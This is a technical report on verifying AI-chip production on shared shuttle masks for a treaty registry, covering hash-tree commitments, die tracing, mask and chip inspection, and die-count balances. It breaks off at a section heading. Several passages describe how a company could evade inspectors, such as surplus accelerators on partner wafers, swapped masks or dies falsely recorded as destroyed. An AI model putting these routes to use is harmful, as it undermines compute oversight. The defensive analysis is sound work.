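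Answering such questions requires someone to inspect a layout, and the neighbouring layouts on a shared mask belong to other customers. If inspectors suspect one slot out of ten and the foundry hands over the data for the whole field, it reveals the confidential designs of nine customers who are not under suspicion. Some of them may compete with companies in the inspectors' home countries.

Existing contracts forbid showing the layout of a shared mask to treaty inspectors. Under Europractice's *Terms and Conditions*, the broker and the customer must keep each other's confidential information secret for five years and not pass it to third parties. The broker must bind the foundry to similar terms. Rights to the mask work and trade secrets stay with their owner. The terms make no exception for treaty inspectors, so states would have to create one by law. Even a single suspect slot contains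 other people's secrets, because its merged layout includes the foundry's cells and the vendors' blocks.

Philippe and colleagues proposed using a hash tree for a similar problem in arms control. It would commit North Korea to a complete declaration of its nuclear and missile sites but let the country reveal one site at a time, so that it wouldn't have to hand the United States a list of targets.

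For each of the eight slots in a shuttle run, the foundry would hash together the location, the declared details, the hash of the merged layout and a long random number. To build the tree, it would then hash the results, h₁ to h₈, in pairs, and repeat this with the new hashes until one number, the root, is left. The root would go into the registry before mask making starts.

Suppose that inspectors later want to open slot 3. The foundry gives them everything that went into h₃, including the layout itself and the random number, plus three other hashes: h₄, h₁₂ (from slots 1 and 2) and h₅₆₇₈ (from slots 5 to 8). The inspectors check the layout against its hash and calculate:

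h₃ = H(random number, location, details, layout hash)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the registered root, slot 3 has the same contents as at registration. The three extra hashes reveal nothing about the other seven layouts. A field with 95 slots would need only seven extra hashes, or 224 bytes at 256 bits each.

Without the random numbers, an inspector who had obtained a competitor's layout elsewhere could calculate its hash and check whether it was on the run. Every slot needs its own random number for the same reason. Philippe and colleagues add a second random number, supplied by the inspectors, which proves that nobody prepared the commitment before receiving that number.

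Their tree also covers empty locations. They divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 points and give each one a leaf (an entry at the lowest level of the tree), although they expect only 100 to 200 real sites. The country must commit to a point being empty as firmly as it commits to a missile base. The equivalent on a mask is to give leaves to blank areas, scribe lines and the foundry's test structures. A fixed grid would cut through chips, so it would be simpler to use one leaf for each rectangle and leave the map of the field unsealed, so that inspectors can check that the rectangles cover everything. This would reveal the number and sizes of the slots, which gives away much less than revealing the layouts would.

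A leaf can also have layers. In the North Korean scheme, the first layer gives a site's type and location, and a second layer, sealed inside the first, gives the number of warheads. For a slot, the first layer could hold the customer, the process and the stated purpose, and the second could hold the layout. Opening only the first layer might answer many questions.

Since customers can withdraw until shortly before tape-out, the foundry should calculate the root only when the list is final. It can include the previous run's root in each new record, as Philippe and colleagues propose for periodic declarations. That would make it hard to insert a run into the history later or replace an old one.

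Inspectors could also check slots at random, without waiting for a suspicion. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a state could limit its missiles and show that some silos are empty, with publicly available random numbers deciding which ones. Random numbers could choose slots in the same way once the root is fixed. If inspectors opened two slots out of ten on each run, each slot would have a 20% chance of being opened. If someone cheated on five runs in a row, inspectors would have a 67% chance of opening at least one of the offending slots. However, on most runs two innocent customers would have to show their designs.

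More advanced cryptography might reduce that drawback. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines sealed declarations with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A foundry might use them to prove that the declared computing power of every sealed slot is below a limit, but the proof would cover only the declared figures. Proving the same about the layouts would require a program that reliably recognises an AI accelerator from its shapes, and the proof would have to be run on an enormous file.

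The hash tree has the same limitation, because it fixes the data without testing whether the description is true. If the foundry loses a layout or refuses to open it, the inspectors have only a 256-bit hash, from which they can't recover the layout. The treaty should therefore treat a slot that nobody can open as a violation.

The tree is also reliable only if the foundry built it from the data it actually used. Inspectors could reduce the risk of a mismatch by running a program inside the foundry, trusted by both sides, that cuts the full merged field along the map and checks each piece against its leaf. But a dishonest mask shop could still receive the registered data and write a different plate. The root would remain valid, and inspectors could detect the switch only by comparing the registered data with the plate or a finished die.

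## Tracing a finished die back to a registered design

Suppose inspectors find a box of bare dies in a company's laboratory, and the company says they came from slot 7 of a registered shuttle run. To check this, the inspectors need attribution, which means showing that a die is a copy of one particular declared design. A hash tree can establish what the registered design was, but it has no physical link to any die, so other records and marks are needed to connect the design to the silicon.

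### From the layout to the packaged chip

Several companies control these records and marks, and some of the marks disappear in the ordinary course of production.

| Link | What carries it | Who controls it | When it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered layout to mask | Registered hashes, mask data, the number on the plate | Foundry or mask maker | When somebody deletes the data or scraps the plate |
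| Mask to position in the field | Slot map | Foundry, plus the broker for divided slots | When the saw parts a die from its neighbours |
| Field to position on the wafer | Map of exposures, wafer map, number engraved on the wafer | Fab | When the saw cuts up the wafer |
| Wafer to cut die | Dicing plan, scribe-line marker, label on the tray | Sawing company | During sawing (the marker), or when somebody mixes up trays |
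| Cut die to design | Text on the die, and the circuit itself | Customer | When packaging covers the surface or somebody polishes it |
| Cut die to packaged chip | Packaging records, printed label, fuse-programmed identifier | Packaging company and customer | When somebody relabels the package or discards the records |

A die is easy to trace to its design while the wafer is whole. The slot map gives the position of each design in the field. The fab also chooses where on the wafer to print the fields. *Yield-Driven Multi-Project Reticle Design and Wafer Dicing*, by Kahng, Mandoiu and colleagues, treats this choice as a separate design step, because shifting the grid changes which dies near the wafer's round edge are complete. The wafer map then lists every die by row and column.

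Sawing complicates tracing because the usual diamond blade can't stop partway. Each cut runs from one side to the other, so a cut that frees one design may go through another. Kahng and colleagues therefore let the dicing plan vary between wafers, and even between rows of fields on one wafer. In their tests on industrial examples, this reduced the number of wafers needed by 42% on average. Because the plans vary, two wafers from the same masks can yield whole copies of different designs, so inspectors need the dicing plan for each wafer as well as the one slot map for the run.

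Tracing a die also requires knowing how many metal layers its wafer received. Ching and Young (2006) explain in *Shuttle Mask Floorplanning with Modified Alpha-Restricted Grid* that projects on one mask may require different numbers. If a wafer gets four metal layers, only the designs meant for four will work. Two dies from the same slot can therefore look different from above, and one may not work.

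Sawing also destroys the scribe line, including the marker that some Europractice customers put there to tell different chips apart. The fab's own test structures are usually in the scribe line too, so they are also destroyed. That leaves the label on the tray and whatever is on the die itself.

Designers often draw text in the top metal layer, such as a company name, a part number or the circled M that gives notice of mask-work protection under US law. Anyone with a microscope can read it, but the customer chooses the text, and it is identical on every copy. The read-only memory in Tiny Tapeout's chips has the same limitation. A registry could ask the foundry to add a registry number to each slot when it merges the layouts. A label of 50 by 200 µm would occupy 0.01 mm², which costs €275 at Europractice's price for GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process. The number would stop honest customers from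 mixing up their dies, but a cheat with another mask set could copy it.

To tell individual copies apart, someone has to mark each one after printing. Many commercial chips contain fuses, tiny links that a test machine burns electrically to store a number. The number often encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates, which connects a loose die to its place on the wafer. But shuttle dies usually leave the foundry untested, so any fuses are still blank and the customer can later write any number to them. The foundry could instead use a laser to engrave a code on the back of each die, after thinning the wafer and before sawing it. A customer could grind the code off, but if the treaty required one, its absence would be a reason to investigate.

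### Inspecting the mask

These marks are not hard to forge, so tracing a die depends heavily on the mask. If inspectors know that every plate in a mask set carries only the registered designs, they also know that every die printed with that set is a copy of one of them.

Mask makers already inspect their masks closely, because the scanner repeats any flaw in every field. *Mask Inspection System*, a product page from the Japanese toolmaker Lasertec, defines the main methods. In die-to-die inspection, the machine compares neighbouring copies of the same chip on one mask and treats any difference as a defect. In die-to-database inspection, it compares the mask with its design data.

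Die-to-die inspection is simple and sensitive, and it needs no layout data. But when two copies differ, the comparison alone does not show which is wrong, and it misses any error that both share. It would therefore not flag ten identical copies of an unregistered accelerator.

Die-to-die inspection also requires at least two copies of a design, and a shared field often has only one of each. Ching and Young's planning method starts with one copy per project, then adds copies of the projects with the highest demand until the field is full. Kahng and colleagues mention earlier researchers who arranged designs on shuttle masks specifically to allow die-to-die inspection, but a design that appears only once still cannot be inspected this way.

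Die-to-database inspection avoids this problem. A computer first converts the layout data into the image a perfect mask should produce in the inspection machine's optics. The machine then scans the real mask, lines up the two images and flags the differences, and software tries to separate real defects from background variation. Wieland, Kormondy and colleagues (2023), in *Die-to-database inspections of optical patterned masks*, report using the method at an Intel mask shop and note that it works whether the mask carries one die or several. The method also needs computers to prepare the pattern data and detect defects, as well as storage and a network to connect the equipment.

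Large AI processors also need this method, because a die that fills the field has no second copy on the mask, so the equipment exists for advanced processes. *Reticle Manufacturing*, from the American toolmaker KLA, describes machines that inspect leading-edge masks, including EUV masks, in either mode.

Comparing a mask with its data file is very close to the check a registry needs, but the result is only as reliable as the file. The mask maker uses the final mask data, after optical correction, which the customer never sees, so the foundry or its mask maker would have to supply the file. If inspectors accepted any file that the mask maker loaded, a mask with an unregistered design would match perfectly as long as the file contained the same design. Inspectors should therefore calculate the file's hash as it enters the inspection machine and compare it with the hash registered at tape-out.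 They would still have to repeat the optical correction in a few windows to connect the mask data to a readable layout.

A complete check requires inspecting every mask in the set. Skipping even one is risky because a fab could keep an undeclared version of a metal mask and use it to print different wiring over the registered transistors. Chip designers routinely fix mistakes by replacing only one or two metal masks. Mask inspection also can't reveal how many wafers the fab prints or what the circuits are for.

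Sensitivity should be less of a problem. Mask makers look for minute flaws, but an inspector only needs to detect a wrong design in a slot, which would differ from the registered one almost everywhere. The machine could report only the number of large mismatches in each slot, so inspectors would learn whether all the slots match without seeing any customer's layout.

A mask can still be swapped between the mask shop and the scanner. Fabs inspect masks when they arrive and at intervals afterwards, and KLA sells machines for this with algorithms for both single-die and multi-die masks. But Lasertec defines single-die inspection as finding defects without any external reference, so it could pass a defect-free mask of the wrong chip. Yiin's patent *Method and apparatus for database-assisted requalification reticle inspection*, which goes back to a 2012 application, adds a database to these later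 checks. A treaty could require a database comparison in the fab, or inspectors could seal each mask in its carrying case after the first inspection and check the seal before use.

### Comparing a finished chip with its layout

If inspectors doubt the mask records, they can examine the silicon itself. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the best public test of how well this works. It looked for hardware Trojans, which are small malicious changes made to a chip during production.

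*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a test on four chips, made in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, for which the researchers had the layouts. Because the finished silicon couldn't be altered, a "red team" made ten changes to each chip's layout file instead. A "blue team" then had to find the differences between chip and file without knowing what or where they were. Each chip had four logic cells where its altered file had only filler, and six cells of a different type from those in the file.

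The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back until the lowest layer was visible, which destroyed the chip. It photographed this layer with a scanning electron microscope, stitched the images together, aligned them with the layout and cut out a picture of each cell. Software then compared each cell with another that had the same label in the file.

| Process | Area | Cells | Changes found | Unaltered cells flagged | Microscope time |
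|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, the team found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged 517 of 3.4 million cells, or 0.015%. Debris and dust caused 161 of the false alarms. The three missed changes were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row.

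With a method that can find ten altered cells among a million, a registry should easily be able to detect that a die is a different chip altogether. Because the software compares cells on the chip with each other, the layout file only has to give the name and position of each cell. A foundry could provide such a file without revealing the insides of its cells.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images by comparing the positions of vias (the vertical connections between layers), which appear as bright dots. Their software found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original team had missed. At 28 nm, it raised 91 false alarms for replaced cells, down from 343. At 65 nm, it raised more than 5,000 false alarms, where it mistook bright spots in the images for vias. All the computing ran on a laptop and took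 about a day for the 28 nm chip.

The reanalysis also found that in each of the four processes, some cells with different functions look the same or nearly the same from the back, a problem better software can't solve. The 28 nm process had the most such pairs. Dorschel and colleagues expect finer processes to be worse, though they based this on only one 28 nm cell library. A saboteur could exploit these similarities by swapping a few cells. This matters less for a registry of AI chips, because a few swapped cells will not turn a video processor into an AI accelerator.

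A bigger gap for the registry is that these images show the transistors but not the wiring above them. Manufacturers have long sold gate arrays, chips whose transistors are laid out in advance and whose function depends on the wiring. Two gate arrays with different purposes could look identical from the back.

The method is also slow. At the speed achieved on the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about five months to image 100 mm² and nearly four years to image a full exposure field. AI accelerators use much finer processes than any in the study, so imaging them would probably take longer.

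### What X-rays can see

X-rays pass through silicon, so they can show the wiring without destroying the chip. The most detailed images come from ptychography, in which researchers move the sample through an X-ray beam in tiny overlapping steps and calculate an image from how the X-rays scatter. The leading groups do this at synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays.

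Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Scan*, imaged a 300 by 300 µm area of a 16 nm chip in 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nm, and a circle 40 µm across in 60 hours at 19 nm. They confirmed that the connections in part of the lowest metal layer matched the GDSII file. They then put a false wiring pattern into a small part of the file, and their software detected the mismatch.

At those speeds, imaging 100 mm² would take nearly four years at 500 nm resolution and more than 500 years at 19 nm. Holler and colleagues predicted that better X-ray sources and optics would deliver 10,000 times as much usable light, which would be enough to scan a square millimetre at 50 nm in under 30 hours.

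The resolution of X-ray imaging has improved faster than the area it can cover. In 2024, researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute reached a record resolution of 4 nm on a piece of a commercial 7 nm chip. According to the institute's *New X-ray world record*, the piece was less than 5 µm across, and they had to cut it out with an ion beam, which damaged the chip. Data collection took 40 hours, which a synchrotron upgrade could in theory reduce to one, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). In 2025, members of the same group still considered such methods too slow for large-scale chip inspection (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*).

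Reconstructing the image can take even longer than scanning the chip. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* reports a 12.5-hour scan of a 25 by 93 µm piece of a 16 nm chip, after which a single step of the standard reconstruction took 362 hours on eight graphics processors. The researchers were working on a neural network to reduce both the scanning and the computing.

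Inspectors would prefer a machine that fits in a laboratory. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues built one at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology by modifying an electron microscope, which they describe in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). It imaged an area of about 25 by 10 µm on a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours. Their previous detector took 240 hours for the same region, and they think the new one could have done it in under two. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, which is fine enough for the chip's 160 nm wires but not for the finest wires in an AI accelerator. They also had to thin the chip to about 12 µm before imaging it.

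### Which of forty designs is it?

All of these experiments test whether a chip matches its layout in every detail. Inspectors with a loose die from a shuttle run will often have the easier task of identifying which design in the field it carries. If the field held forty designs, they only need enough detail to rule out the other 39.

The obvious first step is to measure the die, allowing for the foundry's scaling factor and any scribe line left around the edge. A measurement to a hundredth of a millimetre will eliminate most candidates if the slots differ in size, but several designs may still fit because brokers sell slots in standard sizes.

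Next, the inspectors can look at the top metal layer through an ordinary microscope. The contact pads and main power lines are usually at least a few micrometres wide, and their arrangement differs from one design to the next. This inspection takes minutes and leaves the die intact. The registry would need only each slot's dimensions and a picture of its top metal. The picture is much less sensitive than a full layout because anyone who obtains the bare die can see the top metal.

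A die's size and top metal are not always enough to identify its design. Some open shuttles give every customer the same ready-made frame, so all the dies have the same size and contacts. A company may also put two versions of a circuit on one run that differ only in a lower layer. In such cases, a registry number in the top metal would identify the design, if the foundry had added one. Otherwise, the inspectors have to destroy a die to examine its lower layers.

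A match from above also assumes that the die came from the registered mask set. A cheat could use other masks to print an accelerator with the size, contacts and text of a registered video processor. To rule this out, inspectors could examine a few small windows, chosen at random, in the lower layers. If a fraction f of the die differs from the registered layout, the chance that k windows all miss the difference is

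(1 − f)ᵏ

If half of the die differs, seven windows will all miss the difference less than 1% of the time. At the speed of the 28 nm test, a window of 100 by 100 µm takes about 22 minutes to image, so seven take under three hours, plus the time to prepare the sample. If only a thousandth of the die differs, as it might after sabotage, reaching the same confidence takes about 4,600 windows. Checking whether a die is the wrong chip is therefore feasible even where a full search for Trojans is not.

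If the die matches none of the forty designs, the inspectors know that the company's account is false but not what the chip does. To find out, they would have to reconstruct the circuit from images. *SoK* (2026) surveys the decades of research on that problem.

Packaging makes it harder to match a die to a registered design. In AI accelerators, the processor usually sits face down on solder bumps, which hides the top metal. TSMC's CoWoS technology joins processor and memory dies side by side on a base with very fine wiring. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) reports that X-ray inspection on the production line has difficulty resolving that wiring, and that dense solder bumps cause artefacts in the images. Inspectors could probably use X-rays to count the dies and measure their outlines, but not to identify a design by its circuits.

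Infrared light passes through silicon, so a camera can image a face-down die from behind once somebody removes the heat spreader. Dorschel and colleagues consider the resolution too limited for checking individual cells. The image may still show the arrangement of large memory blocks, which could distinguish most of the forty designs. If it doesn't, inspectors have to take the package apart and probably lose the chip. Photographing the dies when the foundry ships them would be much cheaper, since most shuttle customers receive them bare.

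## Counting every die on a shared wafer

Matching a die to its registered design and checking delivery records do not show how many other copies exist, because each exposure prints every slot on the reticle, whether or not the slot's owner wants more copies. *Design Space Exploration for Minimizing Multi-Project Wafer Production Cost* (Lin, Wu and colleagues) points out that every exposure prints all the slots regardless of chip size. Sawing the wafer destroys some of the extra copies, but others are working chips that nobody ordered.

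### Why the saw ruins some dies

On a wafer from a dedicated mask set, identical dies line up in a regular grid, so straight cuts can free all of them. The dies on a shuttle wafer differ in size and often don't line up, so sawing from edge to edge frees some and ruins others.

Global UniChip's *Chip Placement for Multiple Project Wafer* (2001), a contest problem from a Taiwanese chip design company, has an example with six designs in one field. The fab prints the field 120 times, which makes 240 copies of a design that appears twice in the field and 120 of each of the others. No set of cuts can free every copy. In a patch of four neighbouring fields, the cuts in the example free one copy of design A, two of B and two of F, and the other seven copies of those designs are lost.

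In *Multi-Project Reticle Floorplanning and Wafer Dicing*, Kahng, Măndoiu and colleagues (2004) count a die as properly cut if no cut goes through it and the strip of extra silicon on each side is no wider than its package allows. Two dies in the field are in vertical dicing conflict if no set of vertical cuts can properly free both, and in horizontal dicing conflict if no set of horizontal cuts can.

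All the fields in one column of the wafer get the same vertical cuts, and all those in one row get the same horizontal cuts. The sawing company therefore has to divide the rows and columns among the designs that conflict. Kahng and Reda, in *Reticle Floorplanning with Guaranteed Yield for Multi-Project Wafers*, calculate how many copies survive if the designs sit in a grid within the field. Suppose the wafer has m rows and n columns of fields. If the dies in a design's grid row have h different heights and those in its grid column have w different widths, the number of copies that the company can save is at least

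⌊m/h⌋ × ⌊n/w⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. On a wafer with ten rows and ten columns, two heights and two widths guarantee only 5 × 5 = 25 copies out of 100.

Kahng and Măndoiu's group tested several ways of arranging the field on ten artificial cases with 9 to 20 dies each, assuming 100 fields per wafer. They measured the dicing yield (properly cut copies divided by copies ordered) of the design that did worst. When a program packed the dies into the smallest area, about 10 of that design's 100 copies survived on average. Arranging the dies on "shelves" and lining up their edges raised the dicing yield by 83.3%, to about 19 copies, and made the field only 5.96% larger. A slower search raised the number to about 24 for another 3.3% of area, which still wasted about three quarters of the copies.

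A layout can save every copy, but Kahng and Reda needed twice the total area of the dies to do so in the same ten cases. None of those layouts would have fitted into the largest field the 2004 study allowed.

Foundries also have little reason to avoid waste on small orders. Lin and colleagues use a price of $1.24 million for a 90 nm mask set with a field of 25 by 25 mm. On their other cost assumptions, processing one 300 mm wafer costs less than $7,000. They find that for small orders the layout with the smallest field is usually cheapest, even if it requires a few more wafers. Inspectors should therefore expect an honest shuttle run to produce a lot of scrap.

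Some of these scrapped dies still work. Global UniChip distinguishes dies that a cut destroys from dies that the company discards because no cut separates them properly. A discarded die can be intact, with pieces of its neighbours attached. It may not fit the intended package, but somebody could trim it or use a larger one. Dicing yield measures only the dies the customer can use, so it can underestimate the number of working chips. A registry should count a die as destroyed by the saw only if a cut went through it.

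### A run with three designs

Suppose that designs A, B and C each appear once in a field, that each wafer has 60 fields, and that each customer orders 200 dies. A and B conflict, so the sawing company can't get both from the same wafer. C is compatible with both.

To get 200 copies of A at 60 per wafer, the company has to cut four wafers for A. It needs another four for B, and it can free C from all eight. Assuming that every die works and that there are no extra copies at the wafer's edge, the numbers are:

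| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 480 | 480 | 480 | 1,440 |
| Cut through by the saw | 240 | 240 | 0 | 480 |
| Usable | 240 | 240 | 480 | 960 |
| Delivered | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| Surplus | 40 | 40 | 280 | 360 |

The three customers placed identical orders, but C's surplus is seven times that of A or B. An inspector could not have predicted this from C's registry entry, because the surplus depends on the other designs. If B had dropped out before tape-out, four wafers would have been enough, and C's surplus would have been 40.

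Large orders make the effect stronger. According to Tech Design Forum's *Share and share alike*, orders on shared wafers range from 40 dies to several thousand. If A's customer wanted 3,000 dies, the fab would have to print 50 wafers to fill the order, and these would also carry 3,000 usable copies of C. A dishonest company could exploit this by putting an accelerator on a shuttle run and having a partner order thousands of copies of a harmless chip on the same run. Both orders would look normal, but the wafers printed for the partner would also carry surplus accelerators.

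Real runs have many more designs. Kahng and colleagues used six runs from the French service CMP in their later work on dicing. One had 24 designs and orders for 775 dies in total. Their best plan for sawing whole wafers needed four 6-inch wafers. Judging by area, each wafer had room for at most 100 fields, so the run would have printed up to 9,600 dies, about twelve for each die ordered.

### The die balance

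To keep track of all these copies, a registry needs a die balance for each design on each mask set:

printed = delivered + in stock + destroyed + rejected + missing

This gives 480 = 200 + 40 + 240 + 0 + 0 for A and 480 = 200 + 280 + 0 + 0 + 0 for C. Inspectors can calculate the number printed by multiplying the exposures in the scanner's log by the number of copies in the field. They can count the stock and check deliveries against the customer's receipts. Any dies still unaccounted for are "missing".

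Shuttle operators already need most of the data. Global UniChip's contest required three files for each mask set, giving the position of every design in the field, the cut lines for each wafer and the number of whole dies of each design from each wafer. Its sample files, which illustrate the format, list 745 dies from two wafers against orders for 600, with a surplus for five of the six designs.

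An inspector who has the slot map, the cut lines and the positions of the exposures can calculate which dies should be whole and compare the result with the sawing company's count. This check assumes that the company followed the declared dicing plan. The company normally sticks the wafer to adhesive tape before sawing, and the tape holds the dies in place afterwards. A photograph of the sawn wafer on its tape would show which dies were whole, and another taken after the company had picked off the customers' orders would show which were left.

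Nuclear inspectors use a similar account. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, defines that term (MUF) as the difference between the stock that the books predict and the stock that is physically there:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed and PE is the physical stock at the end. For C, PB is zero, X is the 480 dies printed, Y is the 200 delivered and PE is the 280 left over, so MUF is zero. If inspectors found only 260 dies in stock, MUF would be 20. MUF corresponds to the "missing" term in the die balance.

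The Department of Energy expects some material unaccounted for (MUF) where a plant handles material in bulk, since measurements of powders and liquids are never exact. Where a plant handles separate items, MUF should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Dies and wafers are items, so their balance can be much stricter than one for plutonium powder. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards glossary gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false alarm rate in tests for missing material. For dies, a false alarm would usually come from a miscount, which a recount can settle.

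Inspectors may not have time to count every die. Suppose a company keeps its surplus in 100 trays and has secretly taken dies from five of them. Inspectors would have to count the dies in 37 randomly chosen trays to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that is short. The IAEA calls that level of verification "high".

However, a MUF of zero doesn't prove that no dies were stolen. If a thief takes 20 copies of C and records them as rejected, Y rises from 200 to 220, and the stock of 260 still matches the books. So inspectors need evidence for every die that leaves the account. The weakest entries are "destroyed" and "rejected", because no customer can confirm them. At plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the IAEA can inspect continuously and witness key operations. On a shuttle run, the operations most worth witnessing would be sawing and, if a treaty requires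 it, the destruction of surplus dies.

A company could also show inspectors the same dies twice. A nuclear plant can hide a shortage in a similar way by temporarily taking material from another plant. The IAEA calls this "borrowing", and its inspectors sometimes visit several plants at the same time to catch it. Surplus dies are far easier to move than nuclear fuel, so if the foundry, the sawing company and the broker all hold stock from one run, inspectors should count it on the same day or put seals on the trays.

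### Where the count can go wrong

#### Defective dies

Some of the printed dies don't work, and often nobody knows which, because shuttle customers usually receive untested dies. A common model estimates the fraction that work as e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit area. At an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 99% of 9 mm² dies would work, but only 45% of 800 mm² processors. Inspectors should therefore be suspicious if a company writes off a third of its small dies as defective.

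A high reject rate is believable for large processors, so a cheat could hide more dies by reporting them as rejects. Rejected dies may also be useful, because manufacturers often sell large processors with the faulty parts switched off. It would be safest to keep counting a rejected die in the balance until inspectors have seen it, whatever its test results.

#### Partial fields

An incomplete field at the wafer's edge may still contain whole dies. A 300 mm wafer has the area of 82 full-size fields, so if 60 fit on it whole, the area left at the edge equals about 22 more. A processor that fills the field would have no extra copies, but a small design could have up to about 22 on each wafer, or 176 on the eight wafers in the example. However, the outermost few millimetres are usually unusable.

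Researchers disagree about whether to use these copies. Kahng and colleagues found that positioning the fields to make the best use of the wafer's edge reduced the number of wafers needed by about 12%. *Reticle Exposure Plans for Multi-Project Wafers* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2007) minimises cost instead and concludes that printing partial fields doesn't pay for small orders. Fabs may print them anyway, because polishing works better if the pattern continues to the edge. The balance should therefore start from the actual position of every exposure, including the partial ones, rather than a standard number of fields per wafer.

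#### Spare wafers

Fabs commonly start more wafers than they need in case some break or fail. If the fab in the example started twelve wafers instead of eight and all survived, it would have 240 extra copies of each design.

Lin and Wu (2008), in *Finding Dicing Plans for Multiple Project Wafers Fabricated with Shuttle Mask*, note that dicing plans can determine the number of wafers before fabrication starts. The registry could record that number, and the fab would have to explain any wafers beyond it. Since the masks can print more wafers later, the registry has to keep the record open as long as the masks exist.

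An uncut spare wafer is hard to enter in the balance because its contents depend on how someone cuts it. One wafer from the example can provide 60 copies of C and 60 of either A or B. Until someone cuts it, inspectors should enter it as 60 copies each of A, B and C.

They also need to track parts of wafers. Kahng and colleagues found that cutting each wafer into quarters, and giving each quarter its own dicing plan, further reduced the number of wafers needed. For the CMP run with 24 designs, the number fell from 4 to 2.75. The fab would still have to make three whole wafers, leaving a quarter of a wafer in stock.

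#### Wafers of the wrong process option

Designs on one mask set may need different numbers of metal layers, and a die is scrap if its wafer has the wrong number. In *A Multi-Technology-Process Reticle Floorplanner and Wafer Dicing Planner for Multi-Project Wafers*, Chen and Mak consider runs in which the fab removes some wafers after the fourth metal layer and adds a fifth to the rest.

A shared run needs more wafers when its designs use several processes. In ten test cases with 10 to 20 designs each, Chen and Mak needed 118 wafers in total when all the designs used the same process, and 146 when they used several. In the worst case, the number rose from 12 to 21.

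If A and B in the example needed four metal layers and C needed five, the company could no longer get C from the wafers for A and B. It would need four more wafers, for a total of twelve. The fab would print 720 copies of each design instead of 480, but the working surplus would fall from 360 dies to 120. An inspector who looked only at the number of exposures would think the risk had grown.

The 480 copies of C on the four-layer wafers would be whole but lack their top wiring. They belong under "rejected", and each wafer's record must include the number of metal layers it received. Otherwise a company could record working five-layer dies as rejected by claiming that they came from a four-layer wafer. Unfinished wafers need separate treatment, because a fab may be able to add the missing layer later.

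#### Deliveries larger than the order

In its notes on Europractice's price list, the research centre imec warns customers of its silicon photonics and gallium nitride runs that it may ship more chips than they ordered, and attributes this to the logistics of multi-project wafers. Neither technology is suitable for AI processors, but any shuttle service with unwanted dies could also ship extra chips.

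If C's customer orders 200 dies and receives 230, the balance should show 230 delivered and 250 in stock. Recording the 200 ordered instead would make the supplier's stock appear 30 dies short and leave the customer with 30 unrecorded dies. Nuclear inspectors routinely investigate differences between what the shipper and the receiver report. For dies, the supplier and the customer should both count each shipment, because otherwise routine over-delivery would be an easy way to pass on a few extra accelerators.

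### What lasers and plasma change

All of these figures for waste assume a saw. Other cutting methods can free dies that a saw would destroy.

Plasma dicing uses a reactive gas to etch away the silicon in the lanes between dies. According to 3D InCites' *Plasma Dicing Enables Challenging Applications Including D2W Hybrid Bonding* (2023), it removes all the lanes at once and could handle dies of different shapes on one multi-project wafer. The lanes don't have to run straight across the wafer, so dicing conflicts largely disappear.

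A laser can also stop partway across a wafer. In stealth dicing, the laser creates cracks inside the silicon, and the dicing company then pulls the dies apart. SEMI's *GDSI Reveals a New Dicing Process*, which promotes a webinar by one such company, recommends stealth dicing for multi-project wafers because it can separate a whole wafer in one process. Stealth dicing requires rectangular dies, according to the laser manufacturer MKS, but lasers that cut all the way through can produce other shapes.

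Laser and plasma dicing both have drawbacks. *Wafer Dicing Using Dry Etching on Standard Tapes and Frames* lists heat damage and residues among the problems with lasers. According to MKS, the use of plasma has been growing mainly for wafers thinner than 100 µm, but the standard thickness at the foundry IHP, for example, is 300 µm. The gases that etch silicon generally don't remove metal, so test structures or metal filler in the lanes would block the etching unless a laser removed them first.

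For the run with A, B and C, a method that freed every die would reduce the number of wafers from eight to four. The fab would print 240 copies of each design, and the total surplus would fall from 360 dies to 120. A treaty might therefore encourage shuttle operators to use lasers or plasma.

But if the fab had already printed eight wafers, the same method would free all 1,440 dies and leave a surplus of 840. A company could declare that it had sawn the wafers, report 480 dies as destroyed and keep them intact. A photograph of the taped wafers would expose this, and examining the dies' edges under a microscope might too, because a saw leaves rougher edges than plasma does. Without such evidence, inspectors should not accept a dicing plan as proof that any die was destroyed.

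## How much AI computing power a shared mask set could yield

If design C in the last example is a radio chip, its 280 surplus dies are only scrap. If it is an AI accelerator, they could become an undeclared computing cluster. A company that wanted to build one with shared masks would need five things to go its way:

- a foundry or broker sells it a slot large enough for a useful accelerator
- the fab prints enough wafers
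- most of the dies work
- somebody packages the dies with the memory they need
- nobody notices.

### From slot area to H100-equivalents

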